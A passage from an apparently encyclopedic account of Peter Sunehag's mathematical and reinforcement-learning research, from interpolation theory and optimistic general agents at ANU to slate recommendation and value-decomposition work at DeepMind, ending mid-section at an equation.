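# Peter Sunehag's career and research, from the Australian National University to Google DeepMind

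## Mathematical training and the years in Canberra

Peter Sunehag is a Swedish-trained mathematician who works on artificial intelligence. At the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, Sunehag worked with Marcus Hutter on the theory of general learning agents, and later joined DeepMind in London and turned to systems of many agents. Sunehag's career covers two problems that researchers often study separately: how one agent should act in an unknown world, and how groups of such agents get along.

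### Interpolation theory at Uppsala

Sunehag received his doctorate from Uppsala University in 2003 with the thesis *Interpolation of Subcouples, New Results and Applications*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Sten Kaijser and Svante Janson as his advisors. Dissertations.se's search results for interpolation theory list Natan Krugljak alongside Kaijser without giving either's role, so Krugljak's part in the thesis is unclear.

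The subject is functional analysis. A Banach space is a collection of objects, often functions, that can be added and scaled, with a norm that measures their size. It must also be complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another converges to an element of the space. One norm may measure how large a function is on average, and another how steep it is. A Banach couple is a pair of Banach spaces inside one larger space, so that an element of the first can be added to an element of the second.

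Interpolation is a recipe for building further spaces between the two. Its use is that a linear operation which behaves well on both end spaces then behaves well on everything in between, so a mathematician can prove two easy cases and get a whole range of harder ones free. The "real method" starts from the cheapest way of splitting an element $x$ into a part from each end space:

$$K(t,x)=\inf_{x=x_0+x_1}\big(\|x_0\|_0+t\,\|x_1\|_1\big)$$

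How this quantity grows as the weight $t$ increases determines which of the intermediate spaces, indexed by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, contain $x$.

Sunehag asked whether interpolating a smaller couple inside a bigger one gives a closed subspace of what the bigger couple gives. A classical example, older than the thesis, shows that it does not always do so. The bigger couple consists of two spaces of functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The first norm measures average squared size, and the second adds the average squared slope. The smaller couple restricts the second space to functions that are zero at the left end. This subspace has "codimension one" because it is defined by a single linear condition. The smaller couple produces a closed subspace for every $\theta$ other than 1/2, but at 1/2 it produces a space that has a strictly stronger norm and is not closed in the bigger one.

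The thesis develops a general theory of when the answer is yes, first for one linear condition and then for finitely many, using a version of interpolation called the regular real method. The theory covers more couples and more interpolation methods than earlier work and implies older results by Kalton, Ivanov and Löfström. Sunehag also used it to settle questions that Krugljak, Maligranda and Persson had raised in 1999 about Hardy-type inequalities, which bound the size of a function's running average by the size of the function. It also settled a question about Banach algebras, where elements can be multiplied as well as added. MaRDI portal's *Peter Sunehag* page lists later articles from this line of work in the *Journal of Approximation Theory* in 2004 and *Studia Mathematica* in 2008. By 2008, Sunehag had already begun publishing on machine learning.

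### From word counts to optimisation

Sunehag's first machine-learning paper, *Emerge and spread models and word burstiness* (2007), is about how words come in bursts in text. Once a word has appeared in a document, it is more likely to appear again than it was to appear at all. The paper compares existing models of this within one framework and adds new ones that treat whether a word occurs separately from how often it occurs if it does. Ecologists had recently modelled the abundance of rare species in the same way.

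Sunehag derived TF-IDF from these models. TF-IDF is a rule of thumb that search engines had long used to score how well a word characterises a document. The score is usually the number of times the word occurs in the document multiplied by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. The derivation uses a cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode data from one source with a code designed for another. This helps explain the logarithm, since $\log_2(N/n)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the occurrence of a word found in a fraction $n/N$ of documents.

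Two years later came a paper on optimisation, with Jochen Trumpf, S.V.N. Vishwanathan and Nicol Schraudolph. Much of machine learning consists of adjusting parameters $w$ to reduce an error $C(w)$ while seeing only a little data at a time. The simplest method steps downhill along a noisy estimate $Y_t$ of the slope. Quasi-Newton methods also keep a running estimate of the curvature and use it to rescale the step:

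$$w_{t+1}=w_t-a_tB_tY_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the step size and $B_t$ is the rescaling matrix. Schraudolph and others had published an online version of BFGS, the best-known such method, in 2007. Existing convergence proofs did not cover it because they required $B_t$ to converge to a fixed matrix, which online BFGS does not guarantee.

Sunehag, Trumpf and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Metric Stochastic Approximation Theory*, proved that $w_t$ converges to the minimum with probability one even if $B_t$ never converges, provided that the eigenvalues of $B_t$, the factors by which it stretches a step in different directions, stay between two fixed positive numbers $m$ and $M$. The step sizes must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and the error function must satisfy some regularity conditions. The proof bounds the expected error after each step by the current error, plus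 a disturbance proportional to $a_t^2$, minus a reduction of at least $m\,a_t$ times the squared slope. The disturbances have a finite sum, so a 1971 theorem of Robbins and Siegmund implies that the reductions do too. Since the step sizes sum to infinity, the slope must then approach zero. With somewhat stronger assumptions and steps proportional to $1/t$, the expected excess error also shrinks like $1/t$, the best rate available.

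The result does not quite apply to the algorithm that motivated it, because online BFGS as published has no guaranteed lower limit $m$. To get one, the user has to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $B_t$, which moves the method partway back towards plain gradient descent. A later version of the 2009 text corrects the theorem on the rate.

That paper lists Sunehag at NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information and communications technology, with an adjunct post in ANU's Department of Information Engineering. By July 2010, ANU came before NICTA in the affiliation line that Hutter and Sunehag (2010) share in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*. A 2011 paper lists only ANU's Research School of Computer Science for Sunehag, as does a 2012 conference paper by Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, on which both co-authors still list NICTA as well. The papers don't give job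 titles.

### Hutter's programme: reinforcement learning without assumptions

Hutter had come to Canberra from IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, with a research programme called universal artificial intelligence. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* describes it as a mathematical, top-down approach to AI. It first defines what a perfectly general learner would do, then addresses how to compute it.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with, returns an observation and a reward, written together as $e_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for each possible history. To compare policies, one adds up their rewards after multiplying each reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor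 $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps in the future is worth 8.1.

An agent that knew its environment could calculate the best policy. Most practical algorithms don't assume that much knowledge, but Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that they typically assume the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the agent sees the complete current state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. Ergodic means, roughly, that the agent can always find its way back, so no mistake is permanent. Universal reinforcement learning drops as many of these assumptions as possible.

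What replaces them is a hypothesis class $\mathcal M$, the set of environments the agent treats as possible, and a prior, which gives each environment $\nu$ in the class a weight $w_\nu$ before any data arrive. The agent predicts with the weighted average of them all, the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

Learning is then automatic, since environments that predicted the data badly lose weight to those that predicted it well. Suppose that there are two candidates with weight 1/2 each, and that an action pays off with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. One payoff raises the weight of the first to $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=0.75$. The Bayesian agent follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture:

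$$\pi^*_\xi=\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi,\qquad V^\pi_\xi=\mathbf E^\pi_\xi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}r_k\Big]=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$$

The last equality shows that the agent scores a policy by its average performance across the possible environments, weighted by the prior.

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that results when $\mathcal M$ contains every computable environment and $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\nu$. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general, let alone search all policies. Hutter treats it as a standard for practical agents to approximate. AIXI also gave the Canberra group a precise definition to criticise, and that criticism led to Sunehag's best-known work with Hutter, on agents that are optimistic instead of averaging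 over environments.

ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* page lists papers from 2012 to 2015 that Sunehag and Hutter wrote with the doctoral students Phuong Nguyen, Mayank Daswani and Tor Lattimore. The csauthors.net bibliography *Peter Sunehag* has twenty-five papers from 2010 to 2014, nine of them from 2012. Not all were about universal agents, as the 2012 list includes two papers at a conference on engineering in medicine and one on detecting change points and outliers in binary time series.

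### Feature reinforcement learning

A second line of the group's work began with a practical problem. Good algorithms already existed for small MDPs, but a real agent receives a stream of raw observations, any of which may be ambiguous. A mouse in a maze that sees only which sides of its cell have walls cannot tell two identical corridors apart unless it remembers how it got there. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, called deciding what to remember an art that takes designers significant effort, and set out to automate it. His approach searches for a map $\Phi$ that reduces the whole history to one of a modest number of states, chosen to behave like those of an MDP so that any standard method can be applied.

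That requires a criterion for ranking maps. Too few states and the agent confuses situations that differ; too many and it never sees any one of them often enough to learn. Hutter's 2009 paper proposed a criterion but left open whether it picks the right map in the long run, and this was the question of Sunehag's first joint paper with Hutter. They treated mainly the simpler problem of predicting a sequence $y_1,y_2,\dots$ without acting, and scored each map by

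$$\mathrm{Cost}_n(\Phi)=-\log \Pr(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\hat\theta_n)+\mathrm{pen}(n,S)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model $\hat\theta_n$ that the map induces. The second is a penalty that rises with the number of states $S$ but grows more slowly than $n$. Hutter and Sunehag proved that if there are finitely many candidate maps, all with bounded memory, and a machine of the same kind generates the data, then from some point on the map that minimizes the total always yields the best available model. This is because a map that predicts worse than another needs at least a constant number of extra bits per symbol, so its excess grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually exceeds any difference in penalty.

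The theorem does not bound how long "eventually" is. For an agent that acts, Hutter and Sunehag had only a partial result. It assumes that the frequency of each action in each state converges, and it leaves open how the agent should choose its actions, a central problem in reinforcement learning.

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) built the first agent of this type to be properly tested in experiments. Its maps are context trees, which use older parts of the history only where doing so helps. The agent takes 5,000 random actions, then runs a randomised search for the tree that scores best under a version of the formula that weights reward prediction nine times as heavily as state prediction. It then estimates the value of each action in each state and refines these estimates by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The initial reward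 estimates treat every action as having already earned the maximum reward once, which encourages the agent to try actions it has not yet taken.

One of the four test problems was the tiger game. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, worth −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once gives an average reward of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is about 97 per cent and the average reward for opening the door is +6.7. An agent that reacts only to the latest sound therefore cannot do well. The search found a tree with 39 states, some of which record several rounds of listening, and the agent earned a positive average reward straight after its random phase. From 10,000 steps on, it matched MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI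 that averages over all context trees up to a chosen depth. An older method, U-tree, needed 50,000 steps to reach a positive average reward.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent learned to listen twice, open a door if the reports agree, and otherwise listen once more and go with the majority. They call this policy optimal, but it cannot be under the payoffs above, because a two-to-one majority leaves the agent only 85 per cent sure, and at that point it should keep listening.

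On the other three problems (a small grid, a cheese maze and a three-card poker game), the agent found 34, 43 and 89 states and performed about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW, apart from a slightly slower start in the maze. It finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. The comparison averages ten runs and omits error bars, and all four problems need only a short memory. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW is the more principled method. The result was still respectable for an agent that uses a single model, since MC-AIXI-CTW averages over an enormous number of them.

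In *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, a doctoral thesis at ANU, Daswani gave the agent a longer memory by replacing ordinary trees with "looping" ones, which can carry a fact across a long stretch of irrelevant history. They gave the best results then known on the TMaze, a test in which the agent must remember an early signal until it reaches a junction. Daswani also introduced a cost based on the value of actions, which allows smaller sets of states, and used it to beat MC-AIXI-CTW on POCMAN, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the board. Larger problems remained difficult because the agent still had to find its map by random search and store its entire uncompressed history for that search.

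## The case for optimistic learning agents

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. If an unfamiliar course of action looks bad on average under its prior, the agent never takes it and never sees evidence that could have shown the prior to be wrong. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a row of six squares. The agent starts on the first square, where every step earns 0. The next four squares earn −1 each, and the last earns +1 in one possible environment and −1 in the other.

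With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the last square is worth about +3.1 if that square is good and the agent stays there, and about −6.1 if it is bad and the agent walks back. An agent that gives the two environments equal weight values the trip at −1.5, so it stays on the first square forever, even if the good environment is the real one. An optimistic agent acts as if the real environment were the most rewarding one consistent with its experience so far. It therefore values the trip at +3.1 and makes it, losing about 6.1 once at worst.

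An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it comes to act as well as possible given the history so far. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve this in every computable environment, because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter then showed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that, for any computable discounting, no agent can be asymptotically optimal in the strict sense across all these environments. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0. An agent that becomes optimal must eventually stop trying long runs of the second action. But in some other computable environment, a long enough run of that action, begun after the agent has stopped trying them, unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never discovers it. Lattimore and Hutter did construct an agent that is optimal on average over time under standard discounting,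 but it is incomputable and never stops exploring in bursts. Sunehag and Hutter instead narrowed the set of environments, at first to a finite set, and looked for an agent that doesn't need these bursts.

### What the axioms permit

Their starting point was an argument for Bayesian agents. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, consider contracts $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ that pay $x_i$ if outcome $i$ occurs. A rational decision maker obeys four rules:

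- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It accepts $x$ exactly when it would reject $-x$, the other side of the same bet.
- If it accepts two contracts, it accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
- It takes a sure profit and does not reject it.

These rules imply that the agent has probabilities, even if no one programmed them in. There is exactly one set of numbers $p_i\ge0$ adding up to 1 such that the agent accepts when $\sum p_ix_i>0$ and rejects when $\sum p_ix_i<0$. In the proof, the acceptable contracts form a convex cone and the rejectable ones form its mirror image. Together they fill the space, so the border between them must be a flat surface through the origin, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the probabilities. For infinitely many outcomes, Sunehag and Hutter used the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard tool of functional analysis,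 the field in which Sunehag had trained.

Bayes' rule follows too. A bet on a second horse race, made after the first has finished, is equivalent to a bet on both races that pays nothing if the first has a different result. A policy is also a kind of contract, since it yields a particular total reward in each possible environment. Choosing rationally among policies therefore means weighting the environments and maximising the weighted average reward, which is AIXI's rule. The argument takes rewards as given and derives beliefs, whereas *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which cites both the 2011 and 2015 papers, derives rewards from preferences.

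The 2015 article loosens the second rule. An agent that rejects one side of a bet must still accept the other, but it may now accept both. The article restates the remaining rules in terms of rejection, so the agent rejects sure losses and combinations of rejected bets. These rules yield a set of probability vectors, and the agent accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under at least one of them.

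Suppose an optimistic agent's set contains two beliefs about a coin, a 40 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of heads. It will accept both a bet that wins 0.9 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the reverse bet. Together, the two bets lose 0.1 whatever happens, and this guaranteed loss is the classic objection to such preferences. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent takes one bet at a time, and that when an outcome is revealed only to those who bet, betting is the only way to learn. Economists had generally used sets of probabilities to model caution, but Sunehag and Hutter argue that an agent that has to generate its own experience has reason to be optimistic.

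They grant that the strict rules suit an agent that can plan its whole life at once. An agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man but plans only one at a time has no reason to give up reward for knowledge it would use in later games. The row of squares fits this reading, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the Bayesian agent would value the trip at about +42 and go. Optimism is thus largely a correction for short horizons, though Bayesian agents with a bad enough prior also need it.

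### The 2012 algorithm and its error bound

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, turned the idea into an algorithm for a finite class $\mathcal M$ of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one:

1. Among the environments that fit everything seen so far, find the environment and policy that together promise the most discounted reward.
2. Follow that policy.
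3. After each observation and reward, delete every environment that would have produced something else.
4. Keep to the policy while its environment survives. When that environment goes, return to step 1.

The class is finite, so deletions eventually stop. From then on, the agent's chosen environment correctly predicts everything the agent sees, and the agent earns exactly the reward that environment predicted. The true environment was never deleted, so it was among the candidates when the agent chose, and the predicted reward was at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment. The agent is therefore acting optimally. Its hypothesis may still be false, but only about the results of courses of action it never takes. The proof also requires the chosen environment to remain the one with the highest predicted reward as time passes. Geometric discounting ensures this because it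 never reverses the ranking of two future rewards as they draw nearer.

The agent's value falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best available on at most

$$|\mathcal M|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{\gamma-1}$$

steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with enough look-ahead the remaining rewards are worth less than $\varepsilon$ in total. The fraction is an upper bound on that look-ahead. A serious shortfall can occur only if the current hypothesis is going to fail within it, and each environment can fail only once. For 10 environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$ (a tenth of the largest possible value), the fraction is $\log(0.1)/(-0.1)\approx23$ and the bound is about 230 steps. The 2015 article replaces $|\mathcal M|$ by $|\mathcal M|-1$, since the true environment never fails, which gives about 207. Neither version limits when the bad steps occur. Two environments may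 agree for a million steps before they part.

If environments involve chance, an observation rarely rules one out completely, so the agent deletes an environment when the probability it gave to the history so far falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment in the class gave. Suppose one environment predicts a payoff with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3. Each payoff cuts the second one's relative score to a third, so with $z=0.01$ five payoffs in a row eliminate it. Bad luck can also eliminate the true environment, but the chance of this is at most $z(|\mathcal M|-1)$, or 9 per cent for 10 environments and $z=0.01$. A smaller $z$ lowers this risk but takes longer to eliminate false environments. If the true environment survives, the predictions of all the survivors converge along the agent's path, and the agent's value comes within any chosen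 distance of the optimum. The 2012 paper gives no error bound for this case.

The 2015 article also covers infinite lists of environments, which the agent adds to its working class one by one. If it adds them slowly enough, the share of steps with mistakes tends to zero, at least in deterministic environments, but the agent then takes longer to add the true environment.

*Optimistic AIXI*, written by the same two authors for a conference in Oxford in December 2012, concerns optimism about priors. AIXI's prior depends on program length, which depends on the programming language. According to the 2015 article, the optimistic version keeps several such priors and acts on whichever currently predicts the most reward. It becomes optimal if every prior gives the true environment some weight and if, from some time on, at least one prior always predicts at least as much reward as the agent could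 obtain in the true environment. Ordinary AIXI has the same guarantee only if its single prior always predicts that much. The agent cannot check the second condition, since it refers to the true environment.

### Optimism against pure exploration

The 2015 article uses ranges of possible return to separate optimism from two other ways of choosing:

| Possible return | Average, if evenly spread | Best case | Width of range |
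|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.85 | 0.525 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

An expected-utility maximiser takes the second option. An optimist takes the third, because it might be the best. A pure explorer takes whichever option it is most uncertain about. Given only the first two, the explorer takes the first, even though the first option's best outcome is worse than the second's worst. Given all three, the explorer and the optimist both start with the third. If it turns out to pay 0.5, the explorer tries the first next, while the optimist moves to the second and never tries the first.

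Sunehag had helped to design an agent of the exploring kind. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MERL, short for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. Given $N$ possible environments, MERL looks for the policy on whose value two of them disagree most. If the gap exceeds $\epsilon/4$, it follows that policy for a fixed stretch and compares the return with both predictions. It drops an environment once that environment's accumulated error is too large to be chance. If no large gap remains, all the surviving environments agree closely enough that it can safely act on any of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps on which MERL is more than $\epsilon$ from optimal is at most of order

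$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their hard case has $N$ actions and $N$ environments, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest. Any agent has to try every action often enough to notice. So the dependence on $N$ is unavoidable without further structure, and only logarithmic factors separate the two bounds.

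Two years later Sunehag and Hutter classed MERL's choices as irrational, because it tries to eliminate false environments whether or not doing so could lead to more reward. They proposed keeping MERL's test for deleting environments but choosing actions optimistically. They proved a matching bound only for $\gamma=0$, where only the next reward counts, and conjectured the general case, so MERL has the stronger theorem.

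Optimism has its own weakness, which a version of the tiger game from the feature-learning experiments illustrates. If the gold always stays behind the same door and listening always reveals which one, there are two possible deterministic environments, and in each of them listening wastes 1 unit of reward. The optimistic agent therefore opens a door at once, with an even chance of receiving −100. A Bayesian agent with equal weights listens first. The 2012 algorithm plans as though it knew its chosen environment to be the true one, so it won't give up reward for information and learns only when results fall short of its expectations.

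### Laws

A bound proportional to the number of environments is weak, because realistic classes are enormous. An agent does far better in an ordinary Markov decision process, since learning what one action does in one state rules out every environment where that action has a different effect in that state. The 2015 article generalises this with laws, which are partial environments. Given the history and the next action, a law predicts some features of the next observation and leaves the others unspecified.

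With 20 features, each always 0 or always 1, two candidate laws per feature make 40 laws. Choosing one law for each feature generates $2^{20}$, or about a million, environments. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the earlier bound allows about 24 million bad steps, while the bound for laws allows about 460.

That bound replaces $|\mathcal M|$ by $|\mathcal T|-l$, where $\mathcal T$ is the set of laws and $l$ is the smallest number of laws that makes a full environment (here $40-20=20$). It holds under these conditions:

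- The set of laws is finite and every law is deterministic.
- The true environment comes from a subset of the laws that is complete, so that in every situation some law predicts each feature, and coherent, so that no two of its laws ever disagree.
- The agent discards a law as soon as an observation contradicts it, and then chooses optimistically among all the environments that complete and coherent subsets of the remaining laws generate.

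Coherence lets the agent discard a law permanently, because without it a law could fail in one situation and still belong to the true environment in another.

Any class of environments can be described this way by giving each environment its own law, but that brings no improvement. The gain depends on a designer finding a small set of laws that includes the true ones. The 20-feature example also slightly overstates the benefit, because a single observation reveals all the features and the actual number of mistakes is tiny under either count. Laws matter more when each applies only in certain situations, so that the agent encounters them one at a time. Sunehag and Hutter covered laws that involve chance in a separate 2015 conference paper.

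### Traps

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it can do from its current position. An agent that ruins its own prospects therefore counts as optimal from then on, because it can no longer do any better. Lattimore and Hutter had noted this in 2011, and Lattimore and colleagues pointed out that in some classes the algorithm with the fewest errors would go straight into a trap. Sunehag and Hutter fully accept this point, which is why they require rational choices as well as good bounds.

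Rational choice does not prevent disaster either. In an example of Hutter's, one action leads to heaven (the maximum reward for ever) and the other to hell (the minimum for ever), and the agent has no way to know which is which. No agent can guarantee a good outcome in this case. For less extreme cases, Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a pessimist first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in the class, and that the optimist choose among the rest. The bounds then apply only to the remaining actions, which may not include the best one. In the heaven-and-hell example, the pessimist rules out both actions, so the agent has to consider both anyway.

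The basic algorithm ignores how many environments predict a bad result. If an action leads to hell in nine out of ten environments and to heaven in the tenth, the optimistic agent takes it. The algorithm badly needs a remedy for this, but the proposed one is a sketch without a theorem.

### Bad priors and Thompson sampling

Bayesian agents have more fundamental problems than timidity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy and gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. As long as the agent obeys, this environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence counts against it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weights can be set so that the agent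 expects at most 0.09 from disobeying, and it then obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from obeying.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI. They concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of universal Turing machine, the formal counterpart of a programming language. They credit Sunehag and Hutter's *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014) with anticipating this. In the same year, Sunehag and Hutter presented *A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition* at a cognitive science conference. It was one of the papers later incorporated into the 2015 article.

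Leike and Hutter name optimism as one way to relieve the problem. An agent with several priors can escape a dogmatic one if another prior predicts more reward for deviating from the policy, but not if all its priors are dogmatic about the same policy. Leike and Hutter also question asymptotic optimality as a goal, since an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap. That doubt applies equally to Sunehag and Hutter's theorems.

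An agent can also explore by Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. On the row of squares, it has an even chance at each draw of setting off for the far end. An agent that redrew at every step would keep turning back. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimum tends to zero for any countable class of environments, including those that involve chance. Sunehag and Hutter had left asymptotic optimality for such classes to future work.

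Unlike the basic optimist, Thompson sampling also takes account of how plausible each environment is. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the gap shrinks in expectation but an individual run may keep having occasional lapses. It does not escape traps either. Leike and colleagues showed that the total reward lost grows more slowly than time, but only for environments in which the agent can recover from mistakes. Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that no agent can achieve this in general.

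Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, question the framework that AIXI and the optimistic agents share. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they object that AIXI treats the agent as standing outside the world it predicts, an assumption that fails when the world contains other agents that are predicting the agent in turn. The agents they propose predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would defect under classical game theory. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each one's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, provided that their hypothesis classes contain the truth. This is still optimality relative to beliefs, which Leike and Hutter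 criticized in AIXI.

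## First years at DeepMind and the work on teams of agents

Sunehag had moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, by August 2015. His article with Hutter on optimistic agents, published that month, lists them both at ANU, but includes a footnote that Sunehag "is now at Google - DeepMind, London UK".

### Too many actions to try

In December 2015 Sunehag and DeepMind colleagues released two papers on how an agent can choose among a very large number of actions. Deep Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari-playing agents, trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The agent computes this value for every action and takes the action with the highest one. This is easy in an Atari game, which has at most 18 actions, but much harder in a large recommendation system, which may have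 millions of items to choose from.

Such a system also shows several items at once, and the user picks one or ignores them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (Sunehag, Evans and colleagues, 2015) calls the set of items a slate. A common shortcut is to estimate the value of each item separately and show the items with the highest values. This can give a poor slate because adding one item can draw users away from a better one. Suppose item A is worth 10, item B is worth 2, and an ignored slate earns nothing. Users choose in proportion to weights of 1 for A, 3 for B and 1 for ignoring the slate. Showing A alone then earns 5 on average, while showing both earns $(10+6)/5=3.2$.

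Sunehag and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the value of whole slates. With 60 candidate items and ten places there are about $6\times10^{17}$ ordered slates, so the agent fills one place at a time with whichever item gives the highest estimate, which takes 600 evaluations. They proved that a slate built this way has at least $1-1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the best slate's value, provided that the estimates are exact, that an ignored slate ends the session with no reward, and that items further down never draw users away from those above. The last condition does not hold in the example, because of B, or in the test environments.

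The method still worked well in tests on three simulations built from a real recommendation system, with 835, 1,597 and 13,138 items and slates of one, five and ten. The whole-slate agents did much better overall than agents that ranked items separately, which kept including popular items of low value. On the largest simulation, though, the basic agent only matched the best short-sighted policy. Raising each reward to a power greater than 1 during training led to far better results, at least for slates of one item. If rewards are squared, a one-in-four chance of a reward of 6 counts for 9 on average and a certain reward of 2 counts for only 4, so the agent pursues the gamble. This is somewhat like the optimism of the Canberra papers, but no theorem supports it.

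*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015), on which Sunehag was the fourth of ten authors, dealt with the number of actions more directly. Its "Wolpertinger" agent needs a list of numerical features for each action, so that actions can be treated as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. One network proposes a point in that space, a search finds the $k$ real actions nearest to it, and a second network estimates the value of each. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

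The second step matters because a bad action may lie near good ones. Suppose each neighbour has an even chance of being a bad action worth −5 and otherwise has a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. By Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' formula, the best neighbour falls short of the maximum by an average of 3.5 with $k=1$ neighbour, 0.37 with $k=10$ and 0.04 with $k=100$. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few neighbours.

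In the experiments, the agent learned to balance a pole with a choice of one million levels of force, and to cross a grid by choosing among all $2^{20}$ plans of 20 moves. Considering only the nearest action ($k=1$) was enough for both tasks, but the agent failed to learn this way in the simulation with 13,138 items. There, it trained at 23 steps per second when it scored the nearest 1 per cent of items, compared with 1.5 when it scored all of them. However, the simulator helped the agent explore by supplying a set of good actions for its random choices. Without this help, its performance on the larger tasks was typically half as good.

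The method also depends on having useful features. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects that it may not suit actions that are naturally discrete, with no meaningful distance between them. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) still uses the method as a point of comparison. Work on slates also continued with *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which treats ignoring the slate as choosing an extra "null item" and relies on an explicit model of how users choose.

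### One reward for a whole team

Sunehag's best-known work at DeepMind concerns teams of agents that receive a single reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of the many parts of a factory and self-driving cars sharing a road system. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and is not told how much of the reward it earned. Sunehag and his colleagues had released a longer version of the paper in 2017.

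A simple approach is to treat the team as a single agent that sees everything and chooses everyone's action. The number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with eight actions each have $8^{10}$ joint actions, or about a billion. Sunehag and colleagues also found that this approach often produced a "lazy agent". Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration tends to get in the first one's way and lower the team's reward, so training favors keeping the second agent idle.

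The opposite approach is to let each agent learn separately from the team's reward. Each agent then receives spurious rewards, which are rewards for things it did not do and could not see. If a teammate out of view delivers an object and the team earns 5 points, an agent standing in a corridor learns to associate standing there with reward. An agent's teammates also change their behaviour as they learn, so what it learned earlier may no longer hold.

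Value decomposition is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the team's value is approximately a sum of one term per agent:

$$Q\big((h^1,\dots,h^d),(a^1,\dots,a^d)\big)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i)$$

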